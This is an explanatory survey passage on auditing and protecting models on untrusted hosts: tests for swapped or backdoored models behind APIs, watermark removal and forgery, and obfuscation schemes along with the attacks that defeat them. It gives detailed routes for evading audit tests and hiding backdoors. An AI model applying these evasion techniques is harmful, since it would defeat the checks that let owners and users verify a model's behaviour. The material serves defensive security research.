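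A more serious weakness is that the provider can keep the original model to answer the owner's test queries and use the altered model for everyone else. He and colleagues thought that their samples looked too natural for a provider to spot. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* on five methods for making such samples, including He and colleagues' method. They trained a detector on samples they had made themselves, which a provider who knows the method could also do. For He and colleagues' method, the detector recognised 99.8% of the test queries and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary images.

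Hoque and colleagues then calculated that, with the detector in place, an owner would need about 151,400 of He and colleagues' samples to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, but only 221 ordinary images. Even before filtering, the samples worked much less well than in the original experiments. On average, tampering changed the label of 13% of them, compared with 7% of ordinary images. These figures cover 270 altered image classifiers and six kinds of alteration, so they are probably a better guide to general use than the handful of attacks in the original work.

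The provider doesn't always need to know which method the owner uses to recognise the owner's samples. A detector trained only on the other four methods recognised 98% of He and colleagues' samples. It recognised only 54% and 66% of the samples from two newer methods when it hadn't trained on them. Hoque and colleagues tried to design samples that were harder to recognise, but tampering changed their labels hardly more often than it changed those of ordinary images. An owner who expects the provider to cheat may therefore do best to send many ordinary images. These won't expose a well-made backdoor, though, because they don't contain the trigger.

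### Statistical tests of a service's answers

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so one unexpected answer proves very little. Auditors instead collect many answers and compare them with answers from a copy of the model they trust. The owner has such a copy, and users can get one if the weights are public. Otherwise, users can at least compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

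*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that sends each question several times to both the service and the trusted copy, then compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. If the two models are the same, an answer from the service should resemble the copy's answers about as closely as the copy's answers resemble each other. With 25 questions and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected compression and hidden text watermarks with a median probability of 77%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of these differences may have been caused by mistakes in the services' settings rather than deliberate substitutions.

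Cai and colleagues found that a provider can defeat this test by substituting only some of the answers. When a compressed version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model produced one answer in five, the test detected it only about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would wrongly flag an honest service. A provider might also notice when someone repeats the same questions and answer those with the original model.

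To avoid repetition, Zhu and colleagues send 100 different questions, taken from real conversations, once each. For every question, they also generate 100 answers with the trusted copy, score all the answers by how unlikely their words are, and rank the service's answer among them. If the provider is honest, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The test was good at detecting hidden instructions that a provider had added to make a model ignore its safety training. Averaged over all rates of substitution, it detected compressed 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

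Honest services also differ in how random they make their answers, how strongly they discourage repetition and what default instructions they add. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for this. It calculates how unlikely the trusted copy would be to give each answer, then fits the one temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best explains the whole batch. An honest service's settings should affect all its answers in a similar way, whereas a substitute model tends to produce a few answers that remain very unlikely after the adjustment. The test flags a service that has more of these than honest services might produce. For short answers from the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the threshold was more than 7 out of 200.

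The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7% of the time. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit of 200 questions cost less than $0.16 in fees. When Mei and colleagues made the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams equally tolerant of honest variation, neither detected the main substitutes at this rate in short answers.

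API-TAIL still misses some substitutions. It almost never flagged services with 4-bit weights when the answers were short. In long answers, it detected an earlier version of Qwen, as served by its developer, at most 7% of the time, even when that version produced a quarter of the answers. A provider can further reduce its risk of being caught by substituting less often, although it then saves less money. It may also be able to identify the auditor from the account or the timing of the queries, two signals that Hoque and colleagues left out of their detectors.

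All these tests examine text, but many models now act through software tools and may return a command instead of a sentence. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses. Its test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested, but it wrongly flagged 7% of honest services that had added their own instructions.

It is less clear how well statistical tests would detect a backdoor. Auditors don't know the trigger, so their questions are very unlikely to contain it. However, planting a backdoor by fine-tuning might also affect ordinary answers. After only 42 steps of fine-tuning a Llama model on computer code, Gao and colleagues could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knows about these tests would try to keep ordinary answers the same, and the experiments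 didn't test for that.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the owner check an answer without relying on statistics. The owner first records a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the exact weights without revealing them. The provider then sends a proof with each answer, showing that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. Swapping the model, adding a backdoor or editing a weight would make the proof fail, and recognising test queries wouldn't help the provider if every answer needed a proof. But a proof doesn't stop the provider from keeping a copy, and it can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the commitment.

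The main obstacle is the extra computation, because the provider has to prove an enormous number of calculations as well as perform them. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this overhead was substantial for large language models. In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues likewise judge that methods based on zero-knowledge proofs don't yet meet their requirements for efficiency and scale. They use attestation instead, which added less than 11% to the running time of common operations but requires trust in the hardware.

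The provider could prove only a random sample of its answers, which would take less computation. It would have to give its answers before learning which ones the owner will check. If it had swapped one answer in ten, it would have a 0.5% chance of passing 50 checks (0.9^50). Sampling could work well against a provider that is trying to save money, since it has to swap many answers to save much, but sampling would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one answer in a million.

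## Can a watermark still prove whose model it is?

An owner can use the tests in the previous section to check whether a service still runs the right model. Owners use a *watermark* to identify their model when someone runs it elsewhere without permission, such as in a rival service that the provider secretly runs on a copy. At best, a watermark gives the owner evidence for a lawsuit, which may discourage the provider from copying the model but doesn't prevent it.

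The provider has permission to hold the model, so finding the owner's watermark on the provider's servers does not prove misuse. The owner has to find the watermark in a product it never licensed. If several providers host the model, the owner can give each of them a differently marked copy, so that the mark in a leaked copy identifies the provider it came from. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) suggest this way of tracking distributed models in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*.

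A *white-box* watermark sits inside the model, usually in its weights, so the owner needs the suspect model's files to read it. A *black-box* watermark sits in the model's answers, so the owner can look for it by sending queries. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an owner might use both, first collecting evidence through queries and then getting access to the weights through law enforcement.

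### Marks in the weights

Uchida and colleagues proposed an early and much-studied white-box watermark in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The owner chooses a message made of bits, a layer to hide it in, and a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read the message, the owner averages the layer's weights over its filters, which gives a list of M numbers, w₁ to w_M. The owner then calculates a score for each row j:

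- Score: s_j = X_j1 × w₁ + X_j2 × w₂ + … + X_jM × w_M
- Bit: 1 if the score is zero or more, otherwise 0

An unmarked model also produces bits, but they are random. To embed a watermark, the owner has to push each score to the correct side of zero, and doing this by editing the finished weights makes the model less accurate. When Nagai and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, the error rate had risen from 8.0% to 10.6% by the time every bit was correct.

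The owner therefore adds the mark during training. Training works by lowering a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and the owner adds a term to it:

- Total loss: E = E₀ + λE_R
- Embedding loss: E_R = −Σ [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]
- where y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_j))

E₀ is the ordinary loss, λ controls how much the mark counts (0.01 in the experiments), b_j is the bit the owner wants, and the sum runs over all the bits. If the bit should be 1, a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the embedding loss, while a score of −3 adds 3.05. Large networks have many sets of weights that work about equally well, so training can usually find one that also carries the mark. The classifier's error rate was still 8.0% with a 256-bit mark added this way.

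The watermark survived most of the ordinary changes that Nagai and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning left every bit correct, even when the new training images came from a different dataset. *Pruning*, which sets the smallest weights to zero, caused no errors until it had removed more than 65% of the layer's weights. At 80%, only 2 of the 256 bits were wrong.

Distillation erased the mark. The student started from new random weights, and 54% of its bits were wrong, about what guessing would give.

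Overwriting the original watermark with a new one did more damage in the smaller layer. A new 256-bit watermark corrupted 31% of the original bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in one with 2,304. A 2,048-bit watermark corrupted 53% in the smaller layer and 36% in the larger one.

### Rearranging the weights

The owner's calculation depends on the position of every weight. A provider with white-box access can change those positions without changing any answer, by using function-preserving transformations. Suppose that a layer has three averaged weights, each applied to one channel (one output of the preceding layer), and that the secret row is (1, 1, −2):

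- Original weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.2): 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the bit is 1
- Reordered weights (−0.4, 0.2, 0.9): −0.4 + 0.2 − 1.8 = **−2.0**, so the bit is 0

Here the provider has reordered the preceding layer's channels and moved the weights to match. The network still multiplies each channel by its own weight, so it gives the same answers, but the secret row now multiplies the wrong weights.

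Uchida's method still works if the provider shuffles the marked layer's filters, because it averages the weights over those filters and their order doesn't affect the average. Nagai and colleagues give this as their reason for averaging. Averaging doesn't cancel a change in the order of the layer's input channels.

In *And Then There Were None*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested such changes on nine white-box watermarks in networks that classified images, generated them or wrote captions. They shuffled neurons, rescaled them and flipped the signs of their weights. Flipping signs would normally change ReLU's output, but many networks have a normalisation layer just before the ReLU, and adjusting that layer's settings can flip the sign back.

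The watermark message was a 20-character phrase, or 160 bits. In Uchida's scheme, shuffling alone made 87 bits wrong and all three changes together made 81 wrong, compared with about 80 for random guessing. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 91.55%. Across the nine schemes, the combined changes left between 48% and 52% of the bits wrong. The attack needed no training data, no retraining and no knowledge of whether the model had a watermark.

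This result is much worse for watermarks than the pruning tests suggested. Pruning removes many weights but leaves the rest where the owner expects them, while shuffling moves all the weights without removing any. Shuffling can therefore defeat a watermark without harming the model, even when the watermark would survive pruning that nearly ruins the model.

One defence against reordering is to put the neurons back in their original order before reading the watermark. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposes feeding the suspect model specially generated inputs and using each neuron's responses as a code that identifies it. Error correction allows for small changes in the responses. The method worked against reordering in experiments, but restoring the order doesn't by itself undo any rescaling of the weights by the provider.

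### Adding neurons that do nothing

A provider can also add neurons that leave the answers unchanged. In the two-neuron network from the first section, one neuron has weights (1, 3) and output weight 2. Suppose that the provider replaces it with two neurons that both have weights (1, 3), but with output weights 5 and −3. For the input (1, 1), each of them outputs 4:

- Before: 2 × 4 = 8
- After: 5 × 4 − 3 × 4 = **8**

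The layer is now larger, so the owner's secret table no longer fits it. Yan and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of change on the same nine watermarks. The software for reading eight of them could no longer run because the layers were the wrong size. The researchers then let the verifier trim each layer back to its expected size by discarding the neurons with the smallest weights. Even then, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons made the mark unreadable in most cases.

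The main exception was a scheme called Lottery, which stores its message in the pattern of connections that a pruned network keeps. Its message was still readable once the verifier had trimmed the layers. But Lottery failed the earlier shuffling test, with 48% of its bits wrong, so it wouldn't protect an owner whose provider used both methods.

A verifier can undo more of the damage with the original marked model to compare against. Without it, a verifier who knew the attack could find the added neurons, because their incoming weights were proportional to each other, and merge them. The marks were still unreadable because the verifier couldn't tell how the attacker had rescaled the neurons. With the original, a verifier can work out the neurons' correct order and scale and recover the mark.

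Owners normally keep their original model, so they are in the better of these positions in a dispute with a provider. However, an owner who can match the two models neuron by neuron hardly needs the watermark to show copying, because two networks trained separately are extremely unlikely to have thousands of neurons with matching weights. But the match doesn't show who had the model first.

Automatic comparison can also fail if it relies on the two models having the same structure. Yan and colleagues tested DeepJudge, which measures how far apart two models' internal values are. With two of their three kinds of added neurons, all four internal measurements showed too large a difference for DeepJudge to classify the model as a copy. When they split existing neurons, as in the example above, the measurements stayed within the tool's limits after trimming.

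### Secret inputs with chosen answers

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues showed how an owner can watermark a model's behaviour by planting a harmless backdoor in it. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained the model on them along with its ordinary data. An owner can then send these *trigger images* to a suspected service and count how many of the assigned labels come back.

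On a task with ten categories, the marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model did so for 7. The marked model was right on 93.8% of ordinary test images, compared with 93.4% for the unmarked one.

Shuffling neurons or adding useless ones can't remove this mark, because those changes preserve every answer, including the answers to the triggers. To remove it, the provider has to change how the model behaves. Adi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning marked models, allowing the attacker as much data and training time as the owner had used. When the owner had included the triggers from the start of training, the model still gave the chosen answers to them about as often as before. The mark was weaker if the owner had added the triggers to a finished model, and it weakened most when the attacker replaced the output layer with random weights and then retrained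 the whole network.

Retraining a model for a new task weakened the watermark more. After retraining on another image collection, a model first trained on 10 categories still labelled 72% of its triggers correctly, and one first trained on 100 categories labelled 62% correctly. A model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, labelled only 24% correctly after retraining on a ten-category task. That is still well above chance, since an unmarked ImageNet model labelled none correctly. But the researchers measured this by putting the original output layer back on the retrained model, which an owner who can only send queries to a service can't do.

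### Keeping the owner from seeing the mark

A provider that secretly runs a service on a copied model may not need to remove the watermark, because it controls everything between the query and the model. If it uses the copy only inside the company, the owner has nothing to query.

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, combined seven digit classifiers into one service that returned the most common answer. Each classifier had its own ten triggers. Since only one of the seven had been trained on any given trigger, the others usually outvoted it, and on average an owner could confirm at most 25.5% of its triggers. With three classifiers the figure was 34%. A cloud provider might well host several owners' models for the same task, but to use this attack it would have to run all of them for every query.

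Hitaj and Mancini treat 25.5% as too little to support an ownership claim. That is reasonable with ten triggers, because a model that had never seen them would still get three or more right 7% of the time. But with the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues used, in a task with ten categories, an unrelated model would have only about a 1 in 76,000 chance of giving the owner's chosen label for 25 or more. Combining models therefore hides a small set of triggers much better than a large one.

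Hitaj and Mancini also describe a method that needs only one stolen model. The provider trains a detector to recognise likely triggers and answers each one with a random label. An owner who tests 100 triggers would then get the label they chose for about 10 of them, no more than an unmarked model would give.

Abstract images are easy for a detector to spot because they look nothing like the photos or digits that customers normally send. More natural test images aren't necessarily safe either, as Hoque and colleagues' detectors showed. But a detector has to be very good to defeat the watermark. If it caught 80 of 100 triggers, the owner would still expect about 28 chosen labels, 20 from the triggers it missed and 8 by luck from those it caught. An unrelated model would match that many only about once in three million tries.

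### Forged claims of ownership

A provider accused of theft may claim that the model is its own and produce a watermark as evidence. With Uchida's scheme, it could do this without changing the model, because anyone who has the weights can make up a secret table afterwards. In the example above, the row (1, 1, −2) gave a score of 0.1, which is read as a 1. A forger who wants a 0 can use (−1, −1, 2) instead, which gives −0.1. By choosing the sign of each row this way, the forger can "read" any message from any model.

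A secret table is therefore good evidence only if the owner can show that it existed before the forger saw the weights. Adi and colleagues solve the same problem for trigger images by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels on a time-stamped public record. The owner of a hosted model should publish the commitment before uploading the model, because a provider could register a forged claim as soon as it receives the file.

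To prove its claim, the owner has to reveal the triggers, and anyone who has seen them can remove the watermark by training the model further. A trustworthy judge could keep the triggers secret. Otherwise, the owner can plant several sets and reveal one per dispute, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy. Adi and colleagues also outline a zero-knowledge proof that would keep the triggers hidden, but they leave making it efficient enough for practical use as an open problem.

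A forger can also train a second watermark into the model. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) tests this on models marked with Adi and colleagues' method, using 5,000 of the original training images and at most ten passes through the data. The models then gave the forger's chosen labels for 93% to 98% of the forged triggers, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. In the digit and face recognisers, accuracy on the true owner's triggers also fell from almost 100% to about 50%.

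The two teams disagree about whether further training would reveal the forgery. In Adi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened the newer, forged mark much more than the original, which would help a judge tell them apart. Li and colleagues repeated the test with what they describe as the same set-up and found the reverse. On three of their four tasks, the forged mark stayed at about 82% on average after fine-tuning, while the original fell to about 57%. Because these results conflict, a judge would do better to rely on dated commitments.

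Li and colleagues propose a watermark meant to prevent anyone from adding a second one. The owner signs a statement with a private cryptographic key, and the signature determines a small pattern of extreme pixel values, 6 × 6 pixels in most of their tests. From the beginning of training, the model learns to ignore this pattern but to give one fixed label when an image contains the pattern with its two values swapped. Because the model learns its ordinary task under the same constraint, later training it on a different pattern disrupts everything it has learned.

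When the researchers tried to add a rival watermark pattern to a digit recogniser, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Restoring the accuracy took about ten times as much training as a new model would need from scratch. They also report that fine-tuning and pruning make the model worse at its normal task before they damage the original watermark.

The method has to be applied during the model's original training, so it doesn't suit an owner who fine-tunes a public base model or wants to mark a finished model differently for each provider. The test pattern is also hard to send to someone else's service. The researchers used pixel values of 2,000 and −2,000 in models whose normal inputs range from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would never pass such values to the model, so the owner would probably need direct access to the model.

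### Recognising a language model

None of these removal experiments used a large language model. For language models, people often use the term *fingerprint* for either a mark that the owner adds or a feature that the model already has.

The model's normal answers can serve as a fingerprint, as they did in *Real Money, Fake Models*. But a provider can fine-tune its copy, and statistical tests can detect even brief fine-tuning. That helps an auditor check whether a model has changed, but it makes a changed copy harder for the owner to recognise. The service may still be using the owner's model even if the answers don't match.

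An owner can also adapt the trigger method to a language model by training it to answer a secret phrase with a fixed reply. A single correct reply can be much stronger evidence than a single success with an image classifier. If the owner picks a reply of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possible replies, so an unrelated model has practically no chance of producing the right one. The provider can still fine-tune the model, filter out strange phrases or rewrite its replies, so failing to get the secret reply proves very little.

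An owner with access to the weights can compare the models directly, for example by the layer statistics used in *GPUBreach*. Shuffling neurons within a layer wouldn't change the averages or shares of zeros, because neither depends on the order of the weights, but rescaling would change the averages.

A close match is less useful to an owner who started from a public base model, because a competitor that independently fine-tuned the same base would also closely match the owner's model. The owner has to show that the suspect model contains the changes made by the owner's fine-tuning. To do this, the owner can subtract the public model's weights from both models and compare the differences. If the provider has shuffled the neurons in its copy, the owner can also use the public model as a guide to put them back in order.

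*Merging* complicates the comparison. It combines two models, usually fine-tuned from the same base, most simply by averaging their weights. Since Uchida's score is a weighted sum, the merged model's score for each bit is the average of the two models' scores. Suppose that the correct bit is 1 and that the other model happens to score −1:

- Strong mark, score 6: (6 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the bit survives
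- Weak mark, score 0.1: (0.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = **−0.45**, so the bit is lost

A strong mark in the weights should therefore survive one equal merge, but each further equal merge with an unmarked model halves what remains. It is harder to predict whether a secret phrase will still trigger its reply, because a language model's replies don't change in proportion to its weights. An owner would have to test this by merging its own model with others.

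## Do added overhead and decoy structure hide a model?

*Obfuscation* is meant to make stealing a model less rewarding, whereas a watermark can at best prove the theft afterwards. It changes the model, or the way a machine runs it, so that the answers stay the same but the model is harder to understand or copy. The methods below use only software, and they add computation, memory use or delay.

With all of these methods, the machine still has to compute the right answer, so whatever it needs for that must be on the machine, where a provider with full software access can look for it. How well a method works therefore depends mostly on what it leaves visible and who is looking.

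### Hiding the real model among decoys

Taki and Mastorakis (2024), in *Amalgam*, describe a tool for owners who train a model on a provider's machines and want to hide both its architecture and the training data. The tool runs on the owner's own computer. It starts by padding every training example with invented data. Take a greyscale image of 10 × 10 pixels that the owner pads to 11 × 11:

- Real pixels: 10 × 10 = 100
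- Padded image: 11 × 11 = 121
- Decoy pixels: 121 − 100 = 21
- Ways to place the decoys: 121! ÷ (21! × 100!) = about **1.7 × 10²³**

For text, the tool inserts invented tokens in the same way.

Next, the tool surrounds the real network with decoy networks. Every *sub-network*, real or decoy, receives the whole padded image, but its first layer has a list of pixels to skip. The real sub-network skips the 21 decoy pixels, while each decoy uses a random selection of pixels. Some outputs of the real layers feed into the decoys, but no decoy outputs feed into the real layers, so the decoys can't affect the real model's accuracy. The provider trains all the sub-networks together and returns them. The owner then copies the real layers' weights into a clean network that accepts ordinary images.

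The extracted models were as accurate as models trained normally, but the added training time varied a lot. At the tool's 100% setting, the network has twice as many weights and each image is twice as high and twice as wide. Training on small colour photos then took 2.6 times as long for the image classifier ResNet-18 and 7.1 times as long for VGG16. A small language model took only 38% longer. Taki and Mastorakis call the overhead modest, and their formula for lost performance implies that training at this setting should take twice as long, but VGG16 took far longer than that.

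Amalgam is still much faster than cryptographic methods. For a small digit recogniser, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds without protection and 99 seconds with Amalgam. The same pass took almost five minutes with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, and more than three days with homomorphic encryption.

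Taki and Mastorakis tried several attacks. Two methods for reconstructing training images from gradients (the adjustments that the network calculates during training) produced nothing recognisable after 84 rounds. Two programs for removing noise from photos failed to restore an image with 20% padding. A tool that shows which pixels influence a network's answer gave badly distorted results on a padded digit recogniser with three sub-networks. They also argue that trying every placement of the decoys would take too long, which is true for images but much less so for short pieces of text. In one of their text datasets, 25% padding left only 53,130 ways to place five decoys among 25 tokens, which a computer could list in well under a second.

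None of these tests covers an attacker who reads the uploaded network, so the following is based on analysis of the design. The network must contain the lists of pixels to skip, because its first layers use them. A provider with white-box access can therefore check those lists instead of searching 1.7 × 10²³ placements. If there are three sub-networks, there are three lists to check, one of which is correct.

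The provider can tell which by using each list to remove pixels from a few training images. The correct list leaves clean digits or photos, while a random selection normally leaves a jumble. The provider can also check the connections between sub-networks. If sub-network B takes input from A, and C takes input from both A and B, only A works without the others, so A must be the real one. An owner could prevent this second check by cutting the connections, but the provider could still test the lists.

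The padded data alone can reveal the decoys. A fixed list works only if the decoys are at the same positions in every image, and by default their values are random. In a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a position that is black in every image is almost certainly a real pixel from the margin. Owners can make the decoys harder to find by taking their pixels from real pictures, which the tool allows.

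Amalgam also protects the model only during training. To serve the model later on machines rented from the same provider, the owner has to either upload the network without the decoys or keep them and pay to run them on every query.

### Disguising the timing of the layers

Li and colleagues designed NeurObfuscator against side-channel attacks on a network's architecture. In their cloud scenario, the attacker is another customer on the same machine who has no administrator rights. The tool makes the network run in a way that suggests a different architecture.

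It has eight ways of doing this, including splitting a layer in two, duplicating some of its outputs, and surrounding its filters with zeros. It can add a matrix of zeros to a layer's results, which takes time but doesn't change them. It can also insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged, which is safe after ReLU because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. It can stop the compiler from *fusing* steps (combining several into one), so that the attacker sees more steps than usual. It can also change the schedule by which the GPU works through a layer.

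The owner sets a limit on the added delay. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far, then looks for the most misleading disguise within that limit. The researchers measured success by counting the layers that must be added, removed or changed to turn the attacker's guess into the true sequence, then dividing by the true number of layers. For ResNet-18, the result was 44 ÷ 18 = 2.44, with only 2% more delay. In another test, a layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs looked like one with 207 inputs and 93 outputs, and the disguise added 2% to that layer's delay.

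This is a good result against an attacker who can only take measurements from outside. But a provider that can read the network sees the zeros, the copied outputs and the layers that do nothing. NeurObfuscator is more useful when the model runs inside an enclave and its architecture is still secret.

### Renamed layers and coupled weights

Developers who put a model in a phone app face a similar problem to owners who upload one to a cloud provider, because the phone's owner controls the device. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) rewrites both the model file and the software library that runs it. In one example, it renames a convolution layer, which slides filters across an image, to the meaningless "Tozwyu" and builds a custom library in which "Tozwyu" performs the same calculation. It also moves the weights out of the model file, gives false information about the layers'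 structure, and adds misleading connections and dummy layers.

The disguise adds little overhead. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports about 1% more delay, about 20% more working memory and 3 to 60 MB of extra app size. The disguise stops tools that expect a standard model file, but the library still has to recognise "Tozwyu" and assemble the right weights before it can run the layer.

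Much of the same team then broke this defence in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They built a tool that monitors the library while the model runs and records the weights when the library loads them for a calculation. To find dummy layers, the tool makes one layer at a time pass its input straight through. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is a dummy. The tool then works out what the remaining layers do from their inputs and outputs.

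On ten phone models, including a skin-cancer classifier from a real app, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights and distinguished real layers from dummy ones with 99.89% accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model. A cloud provider could watch a hosted model in the same way.

The researchers' new defence, DynaMO, never restores the original weights. It multiplies one layer's weights by a number and makes up for this in the weights of a later layer. Suppose that the first step of a model is y = 3x + 2 and the next is z = 5y + 1. The owner doubles the numbers in the first step and halves the 5 in the next:

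- Original, for x = 1: y = 3 × 1 + 2 = 5, and z = 5 × 5 + 1 = 26
- Disguised, for x = 1: y = 6 × 1 + 4 = 10, and z = 2.5 × 10 + 1 = **26**

This is the function-preserving rescaling from the first section, spread over layers that may be some distance apart. Anyone who records the weights gets 6, 4 and 2.5 instead of 3, 2 and 5, and no separate "divide by two" step reveals the scaling factor. DynaMO can also use a dummy layer to undo the scaling. Removing that layer then changes the answer, so the earlier test no longer exposes it.

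Many models that run on phones use ReLU6, a version of ReLU that also caps values at 6. The owner of such a model has to scale values down, because scaling them up can push them past the cap. For example, doubling a value of 4 gives 8, which ReLU6 cuts to 6, and halving that gives 3 instead of 4. Halving a value of 8 gives 4, which ReLU6 does not change. The next layer then doubles it back to 8 and applies ReLU6 again, which gives the correct 6.

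According to Huang and colleagues, DynaMO cut the share of weights that the tool could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, while using 28.1% more memory. But a provider that copies all the layers, including the dummies, still has a complete working model. The percentage doesn't reflect this because Zhou and colleagues count weights as extracted only if they are within 0.0001 of the originals. In the example above, all three changed numbers would count as failures, even though together they give the right answer for every input.

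The disguise does prevent an attacker from simply copying a recorded layer into another network, because the layer no longer directly matches the original. It may also make it harder to recognise which public base model the owner started from, although rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the weights in a layer.

### Scrambling a compiled program

A decompiler can often recover a model even if the owner delivers a compiled program instead of a model file. Decompilers recognise operators by their loop patterns, and Zhang and colleagues built FlatD to break up those patterns.

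FlatD is based on an older technique called *control-flow flattening*, which cuts a function into small blocks of code and adds a dispatcher that decides which block runs next. This hides loops, because every block returns to the dispatcher instead of leading directly to another block. But in ordinary flattening, the blocks still contain readable labels for their possible successors, so an analyst can put them back in order. FlatD scrambles these labels with a one-way function and a secret number that the program calculates only when it runs. It then puts a copy of the dispatcher in every block, so there is no central loop to find.

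The researchers tested FlatD on a digit recogniser and the much larger VGG16, each compiled at two levels of optimisation. Without protection, the decompiler BTD identified every operator correctly. Ordinary flattening lowered its accuracy only to 91–97%, while FlatD lowered it to 38–65%. The accuracy of another decompiler, LibSteal, fell to 25% on the digit recogniser and 9% on VGG16.

In a wider test, the protected programs gave the same answers as the originals on all 10,000 test images. They took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long to run, which is a large overhead for a service that answers millions of queries.

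FlatD conceals only the types of operators. Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't protect the connections between operators, their settings or their weights. These can help an attacker infer the hidden types. For example, a convolution and an ordinary matrix multiplication usually give outputs of different shapes, which was one of the clues the phone-model tool used. A provider that only wants to run the model doesn't need to identify any operators, because it can copy the whole program.

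### Releasing a version that runs slowly

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) tries to make large-scale misuse expensive by slowing the model down. Its method, TaylorMLP, replaces some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a *Taylor series*, a sum that approximates a function more closely as one adds terms. To calculate e^0.5, for instance, which is about 1.6487, one can add up the following:

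- Two terms: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5
- Three terms: 1.5 + 0.125 = 1.625
- Five terms: 1.625 + 0.0208 + 0.0026 = **1.6484**

Each extra term makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation. The owner releases only the coefficients, and whoever runs the model has to add up enough terms to get good text.

With four or eight terms, depending on the model, the protected versions were about as accurate as the originals but slower. Producing each token took 4.32 times as long for Llama 3 8B, 8.73 times for Mistral 7B and 3.73 times for Phi-2. Trying to rebuild Mistral 7B's missing weights by training on examples of four tasks gave scores of 2% to 12%, compared with 36% to 59% for the original.

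This may suit an owner who publishes a model for people to try, but it is a poor fit for hosting. If the provider has only the slow version, the owner's paying customers have to use it too, and an answer that normally takes 10 seconds takes 43 with Llama or 87 with Mistral. Giving the provider the fast version as well removes the protection.

A dishonest provider can tolerate the delay more easily than customers can. It could use the slow version as the teacher in distillation and train a normal-speed student on its answers. Generating those answers would take 4.32 times the original computation, but the provider would need to do it only once. It could also feed values into one slow layer at a time and train an ordinary layer to give the same results. The tests on task examples in *Taylor Unswift* are weak evidence against this, because a provider with white-box access could collect as many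 of a layer's inputs and outputs as it liked.

### Filler traffic and shuffled memory

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, hides where the weights are without changing the weights or the calculations. It adds about 300 lines of code to the software that serves the model.

The first part of the defence sends meaningless data over the PCIe link to leave less bandwidth for anyone else copying from the GPU. The second loads the layers in random order, because attacks that record PCIe traffic assume the layers arrive in the model's order. The third scatters the 2 MB pages of each layer across the GPU's memory. The serving software still sees the pages in the right order because the GPU translates the addresses automatically. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges on neighbouring pages fell from 91% to about 2%.

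In the experiments, filler traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Loading also took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Once the model was answering questions, the researchers measured no slowdown when they reshuffled the pages at most about once every thousand steps.

Shuffling had a bigger effect than the extra traffic. Jain and colleagues' memory-dump attack had rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. With the memory pages shuffled, it could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. In the researchers' software emulation of the PCIe attack, loading the layers in random order reduced the accuracy of the stolen two-class model from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

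The researchers assume that the operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, but a provider that controls them can turn off the filler traffic, read the serving software's record of where everything is, or copy the weights before they reach the GPU. Even if it did none of this, the delay wouldn't matter much, because copying the 60 GB of Qwen 3 30B at the slower speed would take a little over ten minutes, and a hosted model may stay in memory for weeks.

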